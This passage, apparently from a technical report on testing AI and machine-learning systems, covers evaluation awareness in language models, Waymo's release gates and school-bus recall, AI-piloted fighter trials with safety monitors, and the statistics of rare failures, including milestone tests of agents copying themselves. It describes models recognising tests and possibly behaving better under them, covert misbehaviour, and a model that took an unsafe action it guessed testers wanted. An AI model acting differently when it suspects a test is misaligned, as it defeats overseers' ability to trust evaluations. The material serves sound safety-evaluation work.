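In some tests, it is fairly common for models to recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic's researchers found internal signs of this recognition in about 26% of problems from a standard programming test and 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. What models write can be a poor guide to whether they recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the institute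 asked the models after an interaction, the older model identified tests 12.5% of the time and the newer one 45.5%, but the rate of mentioning a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested made covert misbehaviour more common, while adding such reasoning made it rarer. Their training against covert behaviour also made models better at recognising tests, so some of the apparent improvement may not carry over to real use. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study of open-weight models in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on the answers.

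In SayDo, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took the unsafe action in 24% of the runs in which its written reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the other runs. But it showed suspicion most often in the first chat setting, where it was almost always safe, and less often when controlling the robot. This pattern would produce rates of about 28% and 37% even if suspicion had no effect within any setting. Alt concludes that awareness does not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one run, the model recognized a simulated test, guessed that the testers wanted it to mix bleach with acid, and did so.

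Unspoken recognition is harder to study because researchers have no record of when it occurs. To create such a record, Donnelly and colleagues trained the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about models that add a section sign (§) to their answers when they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most discussion of tests from the model's written reasoning, but the model still added the sign.

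The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in 15% of ordinary user chats, and in 5% of answers to HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Telling the model that it was under evaluation raised the HarmBench rate to 94%. Telling it that it was not under evaluation cut the rate to below 1% on every dataset tested.

They then used three kinds of method to predict the sign from the model's internal activity before it appeared. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the best version of each kind had a median score of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63. These scores probably overstate how well the methods work, because each is the best of many versions. The model also responded mainly to exam-style questions, so the results are weaker evidence about tests of harmful behaviour, which matter more at a safety gate.

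Testers can make tests harder to recognise by making them resemble ordinary work. In early versions of SayDo, models often suspected a test when the hazard appeared immediately, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks before each hazardous one. The assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. If testers cannot make a fair comparison with ordinary use, Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend that they call the difference undetermined instead of assuming it is zero. If a model does something dangerous in a test, that shows it can, whether or not it recognised the test, so only a clean result needs the extra evidence.

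### What learned systems make easier

Testing a model is cheap compared with flying a rocket. Alt completed 11,480 runs, while a launch programme may struggle to afford 14 flights. Every copy in use is identical to the one tested, so there are no workmanship defects for acceptance tests to find, and the model does not wear out.

Testers can compare two versions of a learned model more directly than two versions of a rocket, because no two rockets fly in exactly the same wind. Since models can be copied exactly, testers can give an old model and its replacement the same 10,000 inputs and examine every case in which the new one does worse.

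Failures are also easier to investigate. A team that has saved the model, the input and the settings can rerun a failing case as often as it likes, which the engineers who investigated Vulcan's second nozzle loss could not do. It can change one detail at a time to find what triggers the failure. If the old model fails half the time on that case and the retrained one passes 1,000 times in a row, retraining has clearly fixed that case. The team still has to try other wordings and scenes, because the fix may not extend to them.

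Engineers can also alter a model's internal activity while it runs, which has few parallels in hardware. When Donnelly and colleagues added a pattern associated with being tested, the share of HarmBench answers with the section sign rose from 5% to 41%. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction reduced the share to 0.2%. Testers could use the same technique to check whether other models behave worse when they are less likely to recognise a test.

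## Staging trials of vehicles that use machine learning

Developers can rerun a chat model thousands of times at little cost, but a learned system that drives a car or flies an aircraft also has to be tested in real traffic or in the air, where one failure can kill someone. Developers therefore test these systems in stages, much as a rocket programme does. Driverless taxis have gone furthest through these stages, and Waymo, an American company owned by Alphabet, has published detailed accounts of its release reviews and crash record.

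### From simulation to a new city

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each new release. A release is a fixed combination of hardware and software for a particular vehicle and use. Waymo reviews all twelve criteria together before it approves a release. The last column of the table lists some of these criteria, and some of Waymo's limits on approval, beside the stage where they matter most.

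| Stage | Can expose | Cannot expose | What Waymo requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Poor reactions to conflicts too dangerous to stage | Anything the simulator gets wrong | A minimum score in each group of conflict scenarios |
| Closed track | Faults in real sensors, brakes and steering | The variety of real traffic | A measurable check for every requirement, and a risk review of any that fails |
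| Public roads with a specialist aboard | Common mistakes in traffic | Rare events | A predicted collision rate, by severity, that compares acceptably with human drivers |
| Driverless, without public passengers | Cars that get stuck or need remote help | Rare crashes | Target rates for improper stops and strandings, and a team ready to handle incidents |
| Public service | Faults that appear only at scale | Faults that nobody counts | A gradual rollout, a cap on mileage, and monitoring that can suspend service |
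| New city or road type | Local conditions | Very little until miles build up | A decision on which new conditions to allow, and a separate share of the mileage |

When the specialist takes over in the third stage, nobody sees what the car would have done, so engineers have to simulate the rest of the event. Rocket tests don't have this weakness. Some companies have cited a falling number of takeovers as a sign of safety, but Zhao and colleagues argue against extrapolating that trend to support a safety claim.

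For the simulated conflicts, Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard. It used a similar comparison after one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that its model predicted an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The model sets a demanding standard for reacting to a hazard, but the comparison does little to show whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly past a school.

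Waymo's specialists recommend targets before each evaluation, a committee of senior leaders reviews them, and a safety board approves them and later decides on the release. Favarò and colleagues do not publish the targets, so outsiders can't check whether a release met them. They say that no criterion formally outranks the others, and that the board weighs them together because nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number. Even so, single events have blocked a release. Setting the targets in advance helps, but a board that weighs everything together can excuse one bad result more easily than a launch manager who needs a "go" from everyone.

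The board also decides how a release may be used. It can cap the mileage, which limits the harm if the predicted crash rate is wrong, and divide the miles between cities so that the release doesn't drive mostly where Waymo knows least about its performance. Rocket programmes similarly limit losses by putting a cheap payload on an early flight.

Waymo's expansion in 2026 followed these steps. In July, Waymo was driving a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist aboard, and was preparing to carry employees without a specialist in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. In Dallas, it admitted riders from a waiting list in February and opened the service to everyone in August, after nearly 150,000 of those riders had used it. Dallas freeways required separate driverless trials before the public could ride on them, even though the cars already drove the city's streets.

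### The 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report by the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. They treated each mile as one test and applied the success-run formula. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The reliability to demonstrate is therefore 1 − 0.0000000109 per mile, and at 95% confidence

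n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below the limit, the fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, and at the human rate that takes 8.8 billion miles.

Ten years later, Waymo reported that its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were driving millions of miles a week, so they would have passed RAND's figure soon afterwards. The table compares Waymo's crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Its counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences.

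| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | About 1,023 | 182 |
| Crash with an airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | 80 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | About 58 | 3 |

Those differences are far too large to be due to chance. Given three recorded serious crashes, the expected number over the same distance could plausibly be as high as nine, which is still 85% below the human figure. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, also favours the cars, though by less. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles, according to Carrier Management (2026), and the reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there were few miles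 to study, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

Waymo's miles do not settle RAND's question, which was about deaths. RAND's requirement of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. NBC Bay Area reported the first fatal crash involving a driverless car in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. *Has Waymo caused a fatal crash*, a page by the Texas law firm Reyes Law, counts three fatal crashes involving the company's cars through August 2026, with their causes unproven. If all three counted, with one death in each, RAND's calculation would require about 711 million miles. Human drivers at RAND's rate would cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, so Waymo's record is compatible with a death rate well below the human one or somewhat above it. RAND's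 rate also covers rural roads, freeways and motorcycles, so it is a rough standard for taxis on city streets.

Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to compare deaths, and its figures leave out freeways for the same reason. In its newest cities, even a record with no serious-injury crashes can be weak evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in these crashes around Atlanta, where its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time. The results for some types of crash are also uncertain. There were nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against 13 expected, a difference that could be chance.

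The total of 271.3 million miles also combines many software releases. Waymo defends this by noting that researchers routinely pool different makers' versions of a technology such as automatic braking, and that splitting the miles would leave too few in each group. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety, but at a gate the board has to judge one release, and most of the miles were driven on others.

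### Waymo and the school buses

By autumn 2025 Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, and their crash figures were excellent. But they had repeatedly passed stopped school buses, sometimes after slowing or stopping first. American drivers must generally stop for a bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo told the agency that it had finished correcting the software in every affected car on 17 November. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reported that on 1 December the company received its 20th citation of the school year from the Austin school district. No collision had occurred when Waymo filed a formal recall on 10 December, covering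 the software of 3,067 vehicles.

By late January 2026, Austin had recorded at least two dozen school bus violations by Waymo vehicles, including at least four since the November update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, though the total is not public.

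So the fix did not end the problem. Whether it reduced the problem is harder to say. Most incidents could come after the fix even if it helped, because that period was longer, the fleet was bigger and more people were watching. Waymo says it saw a material improvement and has had no citations since March. The lack of citations is limited evidence of improvement, because few school buses run in summer and a citation requires a camera or a witness.

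Retesting the driving software alone would not have been enough in one recent case. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators at the NTSB, describes an empty Waymo that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The configuration that needed testing included the assistant, the on-screen question and the rule that let the answer override the software's decision to stop.

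Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo has said that it handles school buses better than people do, and has noted that human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 violations a year before the district reported reducing the number. Waymo may be right, but the comparison requires violation rates per stopped bus for both its cars and human drivers, and the public figures do not include them. Every car running the same software also shares this kind of fault.

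The fault may have gone undetected for so many miles because it was new. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covers software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, that of 5 November. If the fault began with the August release, miles driven on earlier software were no evidence about it. But Atlanta's schools count violations from May 2025, which suggests that some version of the problem may be older. In either case, a crash rate could not reveal the fault, because the violations had not caused any crashes.

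Counting encounters would have been much more informative than counting miles. Showing that a car stops correctly 99.9% of the time, at 95% confidence, takes 2,995 encounters with stopped school buses without a violation. Waymo says its fleet meets school buses thousands of times a week. Even if only a fraction of those buses have their stop arms out, Waymo could collect the evidence in weeks, provided it checks every encounter. Its criteria already include success rates per encounter for traffic rules that it chooses to prioritise.

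Those criteria also list partial suspension of service as a response to a new risk. The Austin school district asked Waymo for such a suspension during the hours when children board and leave buses, but Waymo refused. Pausing near schools for a few hours a day would have cost Waymo relatively little while engineers checked whether the fix worked.

### Learned agents in a fighter

Aircraft testers have long expanded the flight envelope one step at a time. In an article for Breaking Defense, Michael O'Connor, a former US Air Force flight test engineer, recommends the same approach for AI, but warns that an AI system's envelope has more dimensions and may move as the system changes. The same input can also produce different outputs, so a system that has passed tests at certain limits may still misbehave well inside them.

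The X-62A programme tests experimental control software on an F-16 that engineers rebuilt decades ago to imitate the handling of other aircraft. Because such software was always likely to misbehave, the engineers kept the ordinary F-16 controls underneath it. Separate software monitors the aircraft's motion and disconnects the experimental controller when the aircraft exceeds set limits. A safety pilot can also disconnect it at any time.

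DARPA, the US military's research agency, began with simulation, where a learned agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in dogfights in August 2020. Agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, against simulated opponents. This let testers look for differences between the simulator and the real aircraft without risking a collision, and they found some, though no major ones. By September 2023 agents were manoeuvring against a real, piloted F-16. They flew defensively at first, and later nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 mph. Safety pilots were on board throughout and did not have to take over during the dogfights.

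Between December 2022 and September 2023 the programme made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Under the usual rules, each change to the agents would restart their test count. Even if all 21 flights had used the same software and succeeded, they would have shown only 87% reliability at 95% confidence. The programme flew them to find faults and learn how to test such agents. It could change the learned agents so often because the crew's safety depended mainly on the parts that stayed the same.

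In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A while an agent flew it. The Air Force has since planned a modern radar for the aircraft, so that agents can practise against opponents too distant to see, and has begun converting other F-16s for similar tests. In Sweden, Saab and the German company Helsing flew a learned agent in a Gripen E fighter in May and June 2025, also with a safety pilot, and by the third flight the agent faced a real aircraft. These tests do not show that such an agent is ready to fly without a pilot on board, because the safety pilot was one of the protections that made the tests acceptable.

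### What an independent monitor can and cannot do

A safety monitor is a simple, separate system that watches a learned system and takes over when that system crosses a limit, for example by levelling an aircraft or stopping a car. Zhao and colleagues point out that such a monitor may need no machine learning, so engineers can check it by conventional methods, including reading the code.

Testing the learned system and its monitor separately can greatly reduce the hours of testing needed. Suppose the learned system does something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one such event in 1,000. Together they fail once in 10 million hours. Testing them together would take about 30 million hours without a failure to show that rate at 95% confidence. Testing each part to 95% confidence takes about 30,000 hours without a dangerous event from the learned system, plus about 3,000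 staged failures that the monitor catches every time. Confidence in the combined rate is then at least 90%, because each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a part that falls short of its target.

A well-checked monitor can also justify confidence in a car before road trials begin. Under the conservative Bayesian method described earlier, an assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate needs about 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% sure that the car's rate is no higher than the human rate. An assessor who is 70% sure beforehand needs 194 million.

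This arithmetic holds only if the monitor catches real failures as reliably as staged ones. If the 3,000 staged failures were easier to spot, and the monitor misses one in ten real failures, the combination fails once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times more often than claimed. That can easily happen if both systems use the same camera and the sun blinds it. Retraining can also replace familiar failures with ones the monitor has never been tested on, so engineers need to repeat the staged tests after a major change, even if the monitor is the same. Zhao and colleagues give the same warning about moving to a new environment.

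Some dangers are also hard to state as a simple limit. A monitor can measure altitude or the distance to an obstacle, but to recognise a school bus with its lights flashing, it needs much the same kind of vision system as the one it is supposed to check. The vehicle also needs a safe fallback when the monitor intervenes. A car can usually stop, although stopping on a railway crossing or in a fast lane creates a new danger, and an aircraft has to keep flying. A monitor that intervenes too readily can therefore cause accidents, so its false alarms need a limit too.

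### Aviation rules for machine learning

Civil aviation has moved more slowly than the military trials, largely because its software rules expect developers to trace code back to written requirements, which nobody can do for the individual numbers in a trained network.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has produced the most detailed guidance. Its 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them. The agency asks developers to show that their training data represent the conditions in which the system will operate. In November 2025 it proposed turning this work into formal specifications and took comments until February 2026. The proposal does not cover systems that learn by trial and error, such as dogfighting agents.

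The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates systems that stop learning before release from those that keep learning in service. It starts with systems that stop learning, because their configuration can stay fixed during a test, and the FAA plans to gain experience in lower-risk uses first. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked since 2019 on a joint development process for aircraft products that contain machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

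ASTM has published a standard, F3269, for limiting a complex function with a simpler monitor. The standard offers a practical route for small aircraft because a maker can focus most of its evidence on the monitor. It does not yet provide a complete route to approval for a learned system whose failure alone could destroy an airliner, and flight testing cannot supply the missing evidence when the target is one failure in a billion hours.

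## Working out test counts for AI models

A language model is cheap to test, but people may use it millions of times a day. Suppose a developer evaluates a model 1,000 times and sees no failures. The success-run formula puts its failure rate below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. At a million uses a day, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 3,000 failures daily.

### From a clean test to failures per day

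To show that failures average no more than one a day, the developer needs about three million runs without a failure, three times the daily number of uses. The same multiple applies to longer periods, so showing an average of no more than one failure a week takes 21 million clean runs, and one a year takes 1.1 billion. With an average of one failure a day, there is still a 63% chance of at least one failure on any given day. For a 90% chance of a day with none, the developer needs about 28 million clean runs.

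These counts hold only if each run is an independent draw from real use, so 1,000 runs of the same ten scenarios count as ten tests. The runs also have to be drawn from the full range of requests people will make. Suppose one request in 1,000 is in a language the test leaves out, and the model always fails on it. At a million requests a day, that is 1,000 daily failures the test would never detect. A random sample of 3,000 real requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one in that language.

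Safety tests often deliberately differ from real use by including only harmful requests. The limit on the failure rate then applies to harmful requests rather than to all uses. At a million uses a day, a 0.3% failure rate across all uses would allow 3,000 failures a day. If one use in 1,000 is a harmful request, the same rate on harmful requests allows three failures a day.

### Asking the same question many times

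A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer once and a harmful one the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single answer can miss by sending 313 harmful requests, worded plainly and without tricks, to five open-weight models. For each request, they took one answer with the randomness switched off, then 10,000 with it on.

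| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figures for 10,000 answers per request depend heavily on the AI model that graded them. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 on average, 63% of requests would look unsafe even if every answer were safe. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders make mistakes. Still, the tested models differ too much for a uniform rate of false alarms to explain the results. A pass rate based on one answer per request would have missed most of the difference between Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B.

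With direct sampling, it takes an average of 10,000 samples to see a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers. Angell and colleagues reduced this number by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity that made harmful answers more common, then correcting for the change. For example, if the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 50 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one-fiftieth. They could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but the method requires access to the model's internals. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and directs more of the sampling to partly written answers that seem more likely to end in failure.

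Testing one wording more times can't replace testing other wordings. When Angell and colleagues tried 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Checking the one-in-a-million estimate directly would take more than 10,000 samples, but a 19% failure rate would show up within a few tries.

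How to divide a test budget between repeats and new prompts depends on how rare the failure is. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave four models the same 90 prompts up to 100 times each. The estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt. But these were small or older models with failure rates that were often several percent, and 50 answers to a prompt would almost never catch a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

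Repeated runs also show how consistently an agent completes the same task. Suppose two agents both succeed in 60% of runs. The first always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks, so its users can learn which tasks to give it. The second has a 60% chance on every task, so it has only an 8% chance of completing a daily task five days in a row. The consistency score in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) would be 1 for the first agent and 0.04 for the second. The researchers ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task in two benchmarks. All the models had low consistency, and two years of new models had improved accuracy much more than overall reliability.

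### Forecasting failures that are too rare to test

A developer who knows each test question's chance of producing a failure can try to predict what will happen with many more questions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this even when no failure has occurred. It extrapolates from a small test, because the highest failure probabilities often rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows.

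The method has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour.
2. Convert each p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(F) = a·s + b, where F is the fraction of queries that score at least s.
4. For a deployment of n queries, set F to 1/n and solve for the score, s = −(ln n + b)/a. Convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−s)).

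Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, the tenth riskiest has a 0.01% chance, and the line passes through both points. The value of −ln p is then 9.21 for the riskiest query in 100 and 6.91 for the riskiest in 1,000. It falls by a quarter for every tenfold increase in the number of queries, which gives this forecast:

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces the behaviour |
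|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

One answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would probably have shown no failure at all.

Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce harmful behavior. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when tests of 900 queries were used to forecast misuse across 90,000. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

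The average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If that average covers the same set of forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the misuse experiments also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a method for estimating individual rare probabilities more precisely, which could improve the inputs to such forecasts.

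The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source. But users may change what they ask once they learn what a model can do, and attackers adapt to its refusals. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small beta test. This helps more with ordinary users than with attackers.

The models were Claude 3 and 3.5 versions from 2024, now several generations old. A later test on other models was less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts underestimated the highest chance among another 2,050 prompts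 by a factor of about 60, even though the extrapolation was only eightfold.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to two causes, which are that the scores may not follow a straight line beyond the test and that the test may lack a rare and dangerous kind of prompt. In one of their constructed tests, the most dangerous kind made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. They also prove that two sources of prompts can look almost identical by standard overall measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases. A developer therefore can't rule out a missing dangerous kind of prompt by showing that the test resembles real use overall.

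They propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. They tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer. A high forecast is still a good reason to investigate a model, but a low one is weak grounds for releasing it until someone tests the forecast on current frontier models.

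### Testing an agent one milestone at a time

An agent may complete a dangerous task, such as copying itself to another computer, too rarely for testers to see it happen. Testers can instead split the task into milestones, place the agent at the start of each one, and check whether it reaches the next. Phuong and colleagues did this in 2024 with two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models. On one task with four milestones, both models failed all ten attempts at every milestone.

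That record covers 40 separate attempts, but an agent in use might keep trying for days. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, 2026) calculated how many attempts such an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. They found the number depends mainly on what the agent loses when it fails.

At 97.5% confidence, 40 failures in 40 attempts are compatible with an agent that passes each milestone up to 8.8% of the time, because 0.912⁴⁰ is about 2.5%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it must pass four milestones in a row to finish, and the chance of that is 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600. If each attempt covers one milestone, a run of four passes within 169 attempts could start at any of the first 166. The chance of finishing is therefore at most 166/16,600, or 1%. A more exact computer calculation shows that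 the chance stays within 1% for up to 185 attempts.

If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total. The chance of that is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the same record supports the 1% limit for only ten attempts. Over 169 attempts, this agent would almost certainly finish. An agent that saves its files and notes keeps at least some progress, so testers should use the ten-attempt limit unless they can show that a failure erases all progress.

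The difference grows with the length of the campaign. Suppose a developer wants to show, at the same confidence, that an agent has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of completing four milestones in a million attempts. If every failure erases all progress, the developer needs about 1,200 tests in which the agent fails every time. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the developer needs about 16 million.

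To apply any of these limits to a deployed agent, the developer has to assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher than in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the milestone tests do not check it. The assumption fails if the agent learns from its mistakes or reaches a milestone in a better position than testers prepared. The limits also assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route.

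A shared cause can break the assumption too. Suppose an agent can pass two milestones only on computers with an exposed password, and one computer in ten has one. Tests on separate computers would show a 10% success rate at each milestone, which suggests a 1% chance of passing both in two attempts. But an agent that finds the password passes both, so the real chance is 10%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work by Højmark and colleagues in which milestone estimates understated how often agents completed whole tasks.

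### What counts as a failure, and how bad it is

The definition of failure can change both the count and the comparison between models. Broadwater calculated how many incidents each of two models would produce in 100,000 requests similar to the test prompts.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Also answers that should have been refusals | 19,504 | 1,715 |
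| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 |

Gemma looks about 4, 11 or 2.5 times worse, depending on the definition. All the test prompts came from risk categories, so ordinary requests would probably produce far fewer incidents with either model.

In a single pass rate, a wrong date and a deleted database also count as one failure each. Rabanser and colleagues measured severity in a simulated customer-service benchmark, where agents could change bookings and issue refunds. They multiplied the share of tasks in which an agent broke a rule by the average severity of those violations, scored as 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. They excluded the result from the overall reliability score because a good average could hide a rare catastrophe.

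Multiplying severity by frequency can also hide severe violations. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks gets the same result as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. Setting a separate limit for each level of severity is safer. If a company will tolerate a minor error once in 100 uses, a serious one once in 10,000 and a catastrophic one once in ten million, it needs about 300, 30,000 and 30 million clean runs respectively. The customer-service results came from 26 tasks, so even with no severe violations, they would have shown only that the rate of such violations was below about 11%.

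*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) offers some evidence that models with similar error rates can differ in how severe their errors are. Wang scored answers to 10,000 factual questions from each of 21 open-weight models, on a scale from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for a confidently invented one. With human-based scoring, 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different proportions of severe errors, compared with only 31 pairs when AI graders alone were used. The AI graders agreed poorly with each other, and a coarser scale changed the ranking of the models, so the exact differences deserve little weight.

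Wang also tried to predict the number of severe errors on hard questions from the errors on easy ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models and was too low for the other 17. A developer should therefore test for severe failures with tasks hard enough to produce them, instead of estimating their frequency from minor mistakes.

### A procedure for setting the count

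Suppose a company wants an AI agent to handle customer service. It expects 200,000 conversations a day, of which 5,000 concern refunds.

1. Define the failure. The company chooses "pays a refund that the customer is not owed", writes down borderline examples, and decides who or what will grade the results. Rude replies are a different failure with their own limit.
2. Choose the unit of exposure. Here it is one refund conversation. Counting all 200,000 conversations would make the test look much larger without giving the agent more chances to fail. For an agent that can keep working on one task for days, the unit should be the whole campaign.
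3. Set the tolerable rate from expected use. The company accepts an average of one wrong refund a week. With 35,000 refund conversations a week, that is a rate of one in 35,000.
4. Choose the test source. The company draws recent refund conversations at random and disconnects the payment system. It needs simulated customers, because a real customer's next message depends on what the agent has just written. It tests deliberate fraud separately.
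5. Calculate the count. At 95% confidence, the company needs about 105,000 clean runs, or three weeks' worth of refund conversations. If the grader catches only 90% of wrong refunds, the number rises to about 117,000. If the plan allows one failure, it needs about 166,000 runs with a perfect grader.
6. Write down what each conclusion depends on, before seeing the results.

If the company can do only 10,000 test runs and all of them are clean, the lowest error rate it can claim is about ten wrong refunds a week. It could accept that rate, let the agent handle fewer refunds, or add a simple program that checks each payment against the order records.

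| Assumption | Conclusion that lapses if it fails | What the company can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Test conversations match real ones | The expected number of failures a week, and any forecast of the worst case | The failure rate on the conversations tested |
| Runs are independent | The confidence level | A count of the distinct situations tested |
| The grader catches failures | The claim that the runs were clean | Failures that people have confirmed |
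| The model, instructions and tools stay the same | The whole count for the new version | The test set, ready to run again |
| The agent behaves the same when it recognises a test | Every claim based on clean runs | Failures seen in the test |
| The highest risk scores follow a straight line | The forecast beyond the test | The probabilities measured for each query |
| Milestone success is never likelier in use than in the test | The limit on completing the whole task | The success rate from each prepared starting point |

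The result can also go out of date as usage grows, even if every assumption holds. If refund conversations double to 70,000 a week, the same 105,000 clean runs support a limit of two wrong refunds a week, and the company needs another 105,000 clean runs to get back to one.

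## Setting and judging release gates for general-purpose AI models

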